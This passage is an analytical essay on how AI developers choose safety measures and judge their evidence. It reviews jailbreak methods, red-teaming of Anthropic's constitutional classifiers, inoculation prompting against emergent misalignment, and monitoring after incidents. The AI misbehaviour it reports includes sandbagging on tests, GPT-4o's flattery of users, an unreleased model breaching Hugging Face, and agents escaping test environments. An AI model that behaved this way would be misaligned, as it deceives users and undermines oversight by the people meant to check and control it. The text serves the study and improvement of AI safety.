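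The upper bound of 0.3% holds only if the trials are independent, and often they aren't. If the company produced its 1,000 requests by rewording 20 basic attacks, the filter may treat all 50 versions of each attack alike. The test is then closer to 20 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 14%.

### Why real use can break the bound

The calculation also assumes that the tested requests and future ones are random draws from the same pool. But attackers look for whatever the developer didn't test, and when one request fails they change it.

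A small change in wording can get around a model's safety training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough. Other attackers have used languages rare in the training data, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asked them in separate conversations. A public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The 0.3% bound doesn't apply to people who copy a posted attack that works nearly every time.

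Testers in the bug bounty for Fable 5 spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If each hour were an independent trial, the same arithmetic would put the upper bound at about three discoveries per 1,000 hours. At that rate, ten people working full time could expect to find one in roughly a week. The actual rate could be higher, because hours of work aren't independent trials. Testers learn as they go, and a more skilled group might succeed much sooner.

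Ordinary users can also behave in ways that tests don't cover. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often test a model's behaviour in short exchanges, while some harm builds up slowly. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had given harmful advice over several months and many separate chats. A test that scores one conversation at a time could miss this pattern.

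### How far the comparison with conservation holds

Evidence stays useful longer in conservation than in AI safety. The 2012 study of bat gantries was still useful to anyone planning a road several years later, because bats hadn't changed. AI companies replace their models within months, and may change the safety measures even sooner. In the summer after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic retrained one of its filters and narrowed another, so even a careful study of the June filters would have been out of date by September.

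Results showing that an attack works also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues list several attacks that used to succeed, such as writing a harmful request in Morse code, but many leading models now resist most of them. General findings last longer than scores do. For example, attackers keep getting past adversarial training because developers need examples of an attack before they can train a model to resist it. Someone choosing a safety measure can rely on that pattern, but not on the percentage of attacks that last year's filter blocked.

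AI safety measures also face opponents who can share what they learn. A fox may learn to get past a fence, but people who get past a filter can publish instructions for others. People begin looking for ways around a filter when a company installs it, so installing it changes the conditions from those in which researchers tested it.

The worst outcomes, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, are also too rare to count in the way observers could count dangerous crossings at the gantries. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as how far testers get with part of a dangerous task. Substitutes can mislead, as they did in conservation, where counting bats near a gantry made useless structures look successful. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk analysts may need to ask experts for estimates of rare and severe events, although the limits of doing this for AI remain underexplored.

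Finally, some AI models can tell a test from real use, whereas a bat doesn't fly higher because someone is holding a detector. In some experiments, models have performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a bigger problem for measures that try to change the model's own tendencies than for a separate filter that checks its inputs and outputs.

In other respects AI is much easier to study. A conservationist testing a fence has to wait for a breeding season, and then gets one result per site. An AI developer can compare a model with and without a filter in far less time, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The comparison is also cleaner, because two copies of the same model are more alike than any two nature reserves. AI companies also have records of how people use their products, though they share little of this with outsiders.

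The comparison holds best for narrow questions, and on those AI companies have less excuse. A company can easily check whether a filter still stops known attacks after a model update, so relying on last year's result instead looks like complacency. It is much harder to test whether the same filter will prevent a rare catastrophe. A company that relies on judgement there may be doing the best it can, as long as it doesn't present the judgement as a test result.

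### Which measures have the strongest evidence

Catalogues such as the MIT Risk Mitigation Taxonomy list AI safety measures but don't show which ones work. Bengio and colleagues give short verdicts on the main technical measures. The table below ranks some of these measures roughly from best to worst supported. The order is a judgement, since the measures have never been tested in the same trial and have no scores like those the bird experts gave.

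| Measure | What the evidence supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests and replies | Very effective against accidental harm and misuse | Some attacks get through |
| Sandboxing, which restricts what an AI agent can reach | Effective at limiting the harm an agent can do | Prevents tasks that need outside access |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Can keep a model ignorant of a broad field | Works less well on narrow behaviours |
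| Adversarial training | Makes models more resistant to misuse | New attacks keep succeeding |
| Monitoring a model's internal computations | Can be an efficient way to detect deception | Not yet robust or reliable |
| Unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after training | Works in most ordinary situations | Attackers can bring the knowledge back |
| Mathematical proof that a model is safe | Strong assurance in principle | Doesn't yet work for large models |

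Filters probably have the best test evidence because they are easy to switch on and off. But that evidence is weaker for determined attackers than for careless users and casual misuse.

The case for sandboxing depends less on statistics. An agent with no internet connection can't post anything online unless the sandbox has a hole. This makes failure easier to define, and engineers can look for holes directly.

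Removing dangerous material from the training data is a way to make a model safer by design. Safety engineers in other industries generally prefer this to adding a guard, because guards can fail. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, removing such material was ten times more effective than defences added after training at preventing people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. But it may also remove useful abilities, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it seems to work for complex subjects such as science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

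A good first result can be misleading, as with unlearning. A model that has "forgotten" a dangerous subject may pass ordinary tests, then recover the knowledge after a clever prompt or a little retraining. Ziosi and colleagues worry that such fragile measures could give companies unjustified confidence when they decide whether to release a model.

Developers' choices of safety measures match the evidence to some extent. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers have made little use of interpretability tools and mathematical proofs in products, but they have used adversarial training more. The bird managers' choices matched the evidence in a similar way. In both cases, researchers may have learned more about certain measures because those measures were already in use.

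Bengio and colleagues consider human oversight essential in some safety-critical uses of AI, but people tend to trust AI systems more than they should, and nobody can check every reply in a chat service with millions of users. A company could cheaply test its reviewers by planting errors in the system's output and counting how many they catch.

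## What practitioners say about how they choose

Conservation researchers learned a good deal by asking managers where they got their information. No one appears to have published a similar survey of safety staff at AI companies, asking which sources informed a particular choice, such as installing one filter rather than another. The Future of Life Institute does survey the companies themselves. Nearly half of its 34 questions are about whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. But a company's official answers describe its procedures, and the people who made a given choice might explain it differently.

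Researchers have asked practitioners related questions, including which measures they favour, which failures worry them, how they pick test data and whether test scores affect their decisions. Most of these studies measure opinion or awareness, and only a few small interview studies provide much information about how practitioners use evidence.

### Polls of expert opinion

The early polls asked experts what they thought of various safety measures. One in 2023 had 51 respondents. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Their fields ranged from AI safety and critical infrastructure to discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. They particularly favoured three measures: sharing incident reports and security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Each had over 60% agreement in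 all four risk areas and appeared in more than 40% of the experts' preferred combinations of measures.

This agreement isn't evidence that the measures work. All three produce information, and an audit prevents harm only if somebody acts on its findings. Few experts have seen enough audits succeed or fail to learn from the results, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition. Professionals also supported bat gantries before counts of bats showed that the gantries didn't work.

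Consulting many experts helps only if they form their opinions independently. Suppose 75 experts each have a 60% chance of judging a measure correctly. The majority will be right about 96% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time, the same as a single expert, if they all took their view from the same few papers and conversations.

The bird experts in Walsh's study worked from a summary of the research and scored certainty separately from effectiveness. A simple agreement rating combines the two, so an expert who has seen good results from audits and one who merely finds the idea promising may give the same answer.

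Later polls share this limitation. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with statements about thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which a company should act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws on more than 270 experts, who estimated, among other things, how likely catastrophic harm would be if people took "pragmatic mitigations". These estimates are forecasts of what safety measures might achieve, and nobody has yet checked them against what happened.

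*The 2025 Peregrine Report* (MxSchons, 2025) draws on interviews with 48 people closer to the decisions, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, government AI safety institutes and similar places. The interviewers asked them to imagine unlimited money and talent and say which interventions would have a substantial impact over the next two years, which produced 208 proposals. These were probably the right people to ask about evidence, but the question didn't cover what they had relied on for earlier decisions. Assuming unlimited resources also meant that they hardly had to choose between interventions.

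Polls are still useful for deciding what to study. If most experts favour a measure that nobody has tested, a good test of it could affect many decisions. Strong disagreement among experts also shows where new results would be most informative. Researchers could repeat a poll after a major study came out, and if opinion had moved, that would be a modest sign that experts pay attention to evidence.

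### What developers worry about and what they do

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build models trained by someone else into their own software. They interviewed 18 developers, analysed 16 of the interviews, and surveyed 86 more developers. They also sorted 874 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, to see whether developers worried about the failures that actually occur.

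The survey measured awareness and self-reported practice. Respondents rated the importance of eight kinds of failure, from biased training data to malicious use, and all eight averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5. They also rated how often they took various precautions, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), and the averages were around 3. Respondents can call a risk important without having to act on it, so these scores are weak evidence of what developers do when a precaution would delay a product.

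Fourteen of the 16 developers interviewed described testing for failures, but only five described looking into a model's known risks before using it, and three described examining the data behind it. Half relied on companies to follow good practices. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers often take inadequate precautions when choosing a model. Other people's evidence is especially valuable at that point because the developer hasn't built anything to test yet.

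Habit may explain some of this, but survey respondents also agreed strongly that poor documentation was a problem (4.26 out of 5). Developers can't use a model's test results if the company that trained it doesn't publish them.

Developers said they refined their systems more often to fix a model's bad behaviour (3.24 out of 4) than to prevent misuse (2.98), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. This is slight evidence against habit, because people who applied the same routine to every problem would have given similar answers for both. But the difference is small, and nobody checked what the developers did.

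Gao and colleagues also found a mismatch between importance scores and incidents. Irresponsible or unintended use received the lowest score, 4.21, but appeared in 30.9% of the incidents. They take this as a sign that developers pay it too little attention. That inference seems too strong because the score is only 0.35 points below the highest, and especially because the database mostly contains failures that users can see. Problems in training data had high importance scores but few incidents, probably because outsiders rarely trace a failure back to the data.

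Few of the participants built systems whose failure could kill or injure people. Most participants were customers of the large AI companies, so the study provides little evidence about how those companies choose safeguards for their own most capable models.

### How red-teamers pick their test data

Red-teamers often work from a dataset of harmful prompts. They can write their own or reuse somebody else's, and the choice affects which faults they find. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners about this choice. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused them. The interviewers read each participant's published work beforehand and asked about particular decisions in it, rather than about the participant's work in general.

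Some practitioners who reused data said they had found little else available at the time. Others picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, so they could compare results fairly. Those who made their own data thought more about how people would use the system. One began by asking whether the model would serve an insurance company or some other business, since that determines what could go wrong.

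Comparing two attacks fairly requires the same prompts, so choosing a dataset because earlier papers used it isn't necessarily habit, even if it looks like it. But each new study then inherits the faults of the old data. One participant noticed that a popular dataset listed over 100 harmful actions, most of which were the same action reworded. Participants who reused data also adopted its definitions of harm and rarely questioned them, although one removed 100 copyright prompts because he thought the labels were wrong.

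Convention may also explain why 19 of the 22 participants studied only single prompts. One of the other three had found that a model that refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions may give them over a longer conversation.

These findings may not apply to company staff. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry agreed to take part. PhD students need results they can publish and compare, while a company's red-teamers need to find faults before attackers do and may have less reason to reuse old prompts.

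### Whether test scores change decisions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Safety benchmarks measure things like how often a model produces hate speech or goes along with a dangerous request. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release models, but this doesn't show that anyone used the scores to make decisions.

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the US for *More than Marketing?* (2024), of whom eight worked in research, eight in product and three in policy. They asked each person what purpose benchmarks served in their work, how satisfied they were with them, and what risks and benefits came with using them to make decisions. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the use of evidence, though its questions were about models in general rather than safety measures.

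Bad benchmark scores had more influence than good ones. One researcher at a company described colleagues investigating a drop in scores, finding a mistake and undoing the change, sometimes working late to prepare a better version before release. They would have acted differently if the scores hadn't dropped. Another interviewee said a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" to a project. But people in product and policy work didn't think a good score was enough to justify a release, which is reasonable, since even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. A software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, so the influence of bad scores may vary between teams.

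Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry participants said their companies needed safety evaluations to make important decisions. But for these evaluations they used red-teaming, records of user activity and user feedback rather than published benchmarks.

The participants also had little idea whether anyone else used the benchmarks they had made. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. This creates a vicious circle in which practitioners ignore outdated benchmarks, and developers don't update them because nobody seems to be using them.

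Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts can't represent an industry. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so practices may differ for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern in early 2025 interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 consulted experts, and 12 started with what they called "vibe checks", trying the system and seeing how it felt. Several used public rankings to narrow their choice of model, but none ran the large standard benchmarks on their finished product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

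Informal testing is common at large companies too. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) surveyed Microsoft staff and, according to van der Maden and colleagues, found that manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' evaluation effort and that 46.5% of respondents said they chose metrics ad hoc. Fewer than 3% of the nearly 13,000 people contacted responded, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Van der Maden and colleagues also describe teams that collect results they can't use. A team may learn that its chatbot gives wrong answers without knowing whether the cause is the prompt, the search system that supplies documents, or the model. A result can change a choice only if it favours one option over another, so the team may test its product and change nothing, which an outsider might well call complacency. A test that switches one component at a time would help such a team more than a reminder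 to take evidence seriously.

### Neglecting evidence or rejecting bad evidence

Practitioners who ignore published benchmarks may be neglecting evidence, or they may have judged correctly that the evidence is poor. The people whom Hardy, Li and their colleagues interviewed gave specific reasons for distrust:

- **Irrelevant or wrong questions.** One interviewee had read through a leading benchmark and found questions that were irrelevant or simply incorrect. Another had found that multiple-choice medical questions were a poor guide to how models perform in a clinic.
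- **Different definitions of safety.** A company may need to know whether a model follows its own content policy, which no public benchmark measures.
- **Leaked answers.** Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models. One developer therefore estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes.
- **Scores that no longer differ.** When every model does very well, the benchmark can't help anyone choose between them.
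- **Disputed labels.** A developer working on mental health found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful.
- **No clear meaning.** One participant in Li's study said there were no clear consequences for a good or bad score, except that a company could say "my product is okay".

These reasons make it less likely that practitioners simply neglect benchmarks, since someone who had never looked at a benchmark would struggle to name its faults in such detail. The benchmark developers' testimony is especially persuasive because they had good reason to promote benchmarks, yet didn't use published ones in their own companies' evaluations.

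But good reasons for rejecting one source of evidence don't show that its replacement is better. User feedback rarely reveals the dangerous requests that a filter missed. In the study of product teams, a participant working on legal research said that a thumbs-down doesn't reveal which of many possible errors the system made. Red-teaming is better at finding dangerous failures, but its results depend on the testers' skill. Companies seldom share their internal tests, so outsiders can't tell whether those tests avoid the faults that practitioners see in benchmarks.

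Practitioners who disregard benchmarks may also be giving up something useful. Hardy and colleagues found wide agreement that benchmarks are good for comparing models, even if they can't show that a model is safe enough to release. One engineer likened a score to body weight, which is worth tracking from week to week but not very useful for comparing two people. To choose a safety measure, a company mostly needs to compare the same system with and without the measure. A mediocre benchmark may be adequate for that if its prompts still produce some failures when the measure is off. If the model already refuses them all, even an excellent filter will appear to do nothing.

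The interviews therefore favour the more charitable reading of how practitioners decide whether to release a model. They don't show whether that reading also holds for how practitioners choose a safety measure, because nobody asked about that. Several kinds of data would help answer that question.

A company could check, across a dozen or more models, whether its internal test results or its benchmark scores better predicted the failures that users and investigators found after release. If the internal tests did, its staff were right to prefer them. If neither predicted much, the staff were right to distrust the benchmarks but should not have trusted the internal tests either.

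It would also help to know whether practitioners hold their own tests to the same standard. A team that dismisses benchmarks because raters disagree about the labels should be able to say how often its own raters agree. If it has never checked, it may just dislike outside evidence. Cochrane's cardiologists applied this kind of double standard.

An experiment could separate the two readings more clearly. Researchers could show safety staff the results of several tests, randomly varying the quality of each test's design and whether the measure passed. Staff who judge evidence well would respond more to the good tests than to the bad ones, whether the measure passed or failed. Staff acting from habit would favour the measure they already used, regardless of the tests' quality or results. Like the Walsh experiment, though, this would measure intentions rather than behaviour.

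The simplest way to learn how practitioners choose is to ask them about real decisions soon after they make them. Li and colleagues prepared suitable questions about changes to benchmarks: what triggered the change, who decided, what evidence they used and how they checked that it had worked. An interviewer could ask the same questions of the people who last changed a company's filter, and also ask what result would have persuaded them not to change it. Memory is unreliable and people like to appear competent, so the interviewer would also need to read what the team wrote down at the time.

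## What company records show about how measures are chosen

AI companies publish papers, incident reports and policies that explain why they chose some of their safety measures. These records are dated, so an outsider can often check whether a result came before or after a decision.

Company records give a company's stated reasons for choosing a measure, which may differ from its private ones. They also overrepresent choices that make the company look careful, since few companies would write up a measure they adopted without much thought. Despite these limits, the records show what prompted a choice. It may have been a test, an incident, a legal duty or common industry practice, and it was often more than one of these.

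### A filter that testing changed

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a well-documented case of a measure shaped by tests. These filters are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first had people try to break a prototype. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, to look for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, and offered up to $15,000 for each successful report. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would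 give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

The team then trained a more practical version, covering only chemical weapons, with smaller models, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

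The "3,000 hours" and "0.38%" figures describe different filters. People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, while the 0.38% comes from the practical version, which faced only automated attacks.

The tests compared alternatives, so the results could guide the company's choice. Sharma and colleagues tried three filters that were cheaper to build, each a general-purpose model instructed to look for harmful content. The constitutional classifiers stopped more attacks than these filters, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. The team also measured each layer of protection on a sample of the attacks from the bounty programme. Training the model to refuse lowered the attacks' success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding the classifier on answers lowered it to 0.5%.

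### Testing the filter again

Anthropic kept testing after these results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round of attacks on a practical version of the first design. The attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

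The researchers responded by replacing the classifier on requests with one that reads the request and answer together, because some answers look harmless on their own. This version had fewer known vulnerabilities but took 50% more compute to run. They then added a first stage that uses little compute to check every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on signals the protected model already produces, which adds almost no compute.

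| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute, but they are comparing the final system with the compute-heavy intermediate one. Compared with the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold. They also compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But when they measured a first-design system in the new study, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate versions did.

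The security gain is less certain than the saving because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, the expected number would have been 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would have been

(1 + 3.7) × e^(−3.7) ≈ 0.12

A 12% chance is too high to rule out luck. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. If all four systems were equally strong, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer ones would appear by chance about 4% or 5% of the time.

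So the newer designs are probably stronger, but the calculation treats attempts as independent, and the protected model, the questions and the payments also changed between some rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe.

Habit doesn't easily explain this history, because Anthropic kept changing the design in response to bad results. A 44% refusal rate led to retraining, new attacks led to the combined classifier, and that classifier's heavy compute use led to the two-stage system. But the published comparisons are all between filters, so they show how Anthropic chose one filter over another and give much less evidence of why it chose to filter rather than to restrict access.

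### From experiment to production training

Inoculation prompting moved quickly from research into use. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

Bad examples can enter training by accident. For instance, a model may learn to cheat on coding tasks because cheating earns a high score. With inoculation prompting, the developer says in the training prompts that the behaviour is acceptable, for example that cheating is allowed on this task. This should make the model less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that cheats when it shouldn't.

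Researchers published experiments on the method in 2025, and by late that year Anthropic had reported using it to train its production models. Anthropic therefore acted on new research within months, whereas the planners of the Norwich bat gantries didn't change their design in response to two unfavourable studies.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later confirmed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that inoculation prompting could stop the bad behaviour from appearing in standard tests. But the behaviour came back when a prompt resembled the statement used in training, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning.

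The researchers found the same pattern when they tested another remedy, mixing good training data with bad. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers as computer code, the rate was 22.3%. A company that ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

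These experiments were small and artificial. Most used a simpler kind of training than Anthropic did when it applied the method, and the problem shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers made the training more realistic. Dubiński and colleagues think such measures may still be worthwhile if developers know their limits. Anthropic's original choice was reasonable given the evidence in 2025. To keep it evidence-based, the company would need to test its models with prompts that resemble the training data and be prepared to change the method if the models fail.

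### When user ratings outweighed testers' unease

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of a product, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the user data looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

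A/B tests normally assign users at random, which makes them strong evidence, but OpenAI's test measured the wrong outcome. People tend to like flattery, so the model's flattery may have improved its scores. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so measuring approval again was unlikely to reveal the harm of training for approval.

The testers' unease was evidence too, since experienced testers can learn to notice a change in a model's tone. A sensible response would have been to ask the testers what bothered them and then build a quick test for it. OpenAI said it would in future let such concerns block a release even when the user data was good, and would add tests for sycophancy.

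One failure doesn't show that testers' instincts are generally better than metrics. Testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and nobody writes a public explanation of those. OpenAI could test this by recording every objection before release and checking later which were right.

OpenAI collected evidence and acted on it, so habit doesn't explain this case very well. However, the company gave too much weight to what was easy to count.

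### Changes after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, describes what the company changed.

OpenAI first paused work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with possible internet access, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. It also isolated research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another. It paused some training for two weeks, which gave staff time to strengthen its defences and test them by attacking them. The largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account.

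OpenAI also changed its monitoring, which had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test that involved tools. The company now requires monitoring for all such work with models above a set level of capability. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The first constitutional classifiers added a similar 23.7%, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited that system's practical use.

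The August response followed partly from the incident and partly from a rule written more than a year earlier. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability, whether or not it plans to release the model. On August 7 OpenAI decided that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level.

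According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach. That may be true, but any company would prefer to be seen as planning ahead, and the changes came too soon after the breach for an outsider to tell how much it influenced them.

One company's disclosure of an incident can also prompt other companies to run checks they had not considered. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

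In September OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. On November 18 it described its newer safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company had learned that isolated test environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models. It now trains them without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

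A detection in September gives some evidence on whether the changes work. The barriers had failed again and a research model had gained limited internet access, but OpenAI's monitors detected it, and the company responded by pausing training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. One detection doesn't show how many events the monitors miss. To measure that, OpenAI needs cases in which it already knows that something went wrong. It may get some from its newer practice of having teams of models try to escape from their test environments, provided it counts how many attempts the monitors catch.

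EconoTimes also reported on November 18 that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments. A company facing a lawsuit has a reason to present its safeguards well, so the account of them is weak evidence about motives, though it may be accurate.

### Legal duties and common practice

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. The document is the company's official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and a public summary of the framework it needs under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

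The law visibly shaped the document, which covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. OpenAI also commits to deciding every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and to reviewing the whole framework at least once a year.

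Legal duties can lead to evidence-based choices if they require a company to look at results, and some of these do. OpenAI must update a model's report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for instance after a serious incident. The yearly review is less specific. The framework lists possible reasons for changes, including new laws, new capabilities, new safeguards, incidents in the industry and new best practices. Poor test results for an existing safeguard aren't on the list, though the company could consider them when it judges whether the framework is adequate.

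In the same document, OpenAI also cites common practice as a source. It says it drew on industry best practices and two sets of risk management standards, ISO 42001 and one from the US standards agency NIST. It says it also used a proposal for policies that tie safety measures to a model's capabilities, written by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the resulting policies share many features, such as conditions for halting development and schedules for testing.

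Twelve companies published their policies after governments and developers met at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so the policies have a partly shared origin. As with the expert polls, agreement between the policies is therefore weak evidence that the features work.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, its members start with threat modelling, in which they work out who might cause harm, with what skills and by what route. They then select measures that would stop such a person. They test the measures separately to find which are weak, and together because some faults may appear only when the measures interact.

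The Forum also says that developers rely less on methods such as unlearning and more on measures applied after release, such as filters, because they can install and assess these more reliably. That is a good reason to prefer a filter, and it suggests that evidence affects choices. But it favours the measures that are easiest to test, so developers may pass over a measure that prevents more harm because its benefits are harder to show.

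This account describes what members do in general, so it can't show whether a particular company tested a particular filter before installing it.

### What scores for written policies measure

Outsiders have also graded companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

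"Risk treatment" is the part most relevant to the choice of measures. It covers what a company will do about a risk and how it will check that this works. The median score was 21%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. No company scored that high. Companies could therefore do much better just by copying one another's best commitments.

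Under the criteria, a framework should pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, it might require that if a model can help a novice make a weapon, the safeguards must stop a given share of attacks by skilled testers. If they can't, the company should pause development or release. This is close to a written test of whether a choice depends on evidence, because an outsider could name in advance the result that would change the decision.

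Most frameworks don't allow this. Companies often promise to develop safeguards later, and qualify major steps such as pausing with phrases like "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

Companies can reasonably argue that the field is new and that a framework naming a specific filter in 2023 would have been out of date by 2025. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage and that flexible wording may be pragmatic. But a company can set the performance it requires without naming the tool. For example, Anthropic could have replaced each version of its classifiers while keeping the same target for how many attacks they must stop.

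The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks. Under the California act, a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments were present in the documents, not how good they were or whether anyone kept them, and the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic scored highest, at only 34%, although it ran some of the most thorough published tests of a safeguard. A company could also write excellent rules and ignore them. The low scores therefore show that outsiders can't predict companies' decisions from their policies, but not that those decisions ignore evidence.

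### What a panel of experts can grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies on more than their written policies. Its 37 indicators include tests of dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people, bug bounties and scores on safety benchmarks. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and gave grades in six areas.

Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The reviewers criticised frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. They also criticised several leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

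The top three companies all received a C+ for risk assessment, with OpenAI slightly ahead because of its broad tests and work with outside testers. The panel used evidence gathered up to June 3, so the grades don't reflect the July incident. But the Index did advise OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using models widely within the company. By November OpenAI required a safety review before employees could use a model outside the research environment. The grades don't show whether it did this because of the incident, outside advice or its own plans.

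The Index seems to support the framework scores, since both rank Anthropic first and find that even the leading companies fall short. But the Index grades frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use, so the two aren't fully independent and could miss the same problems.

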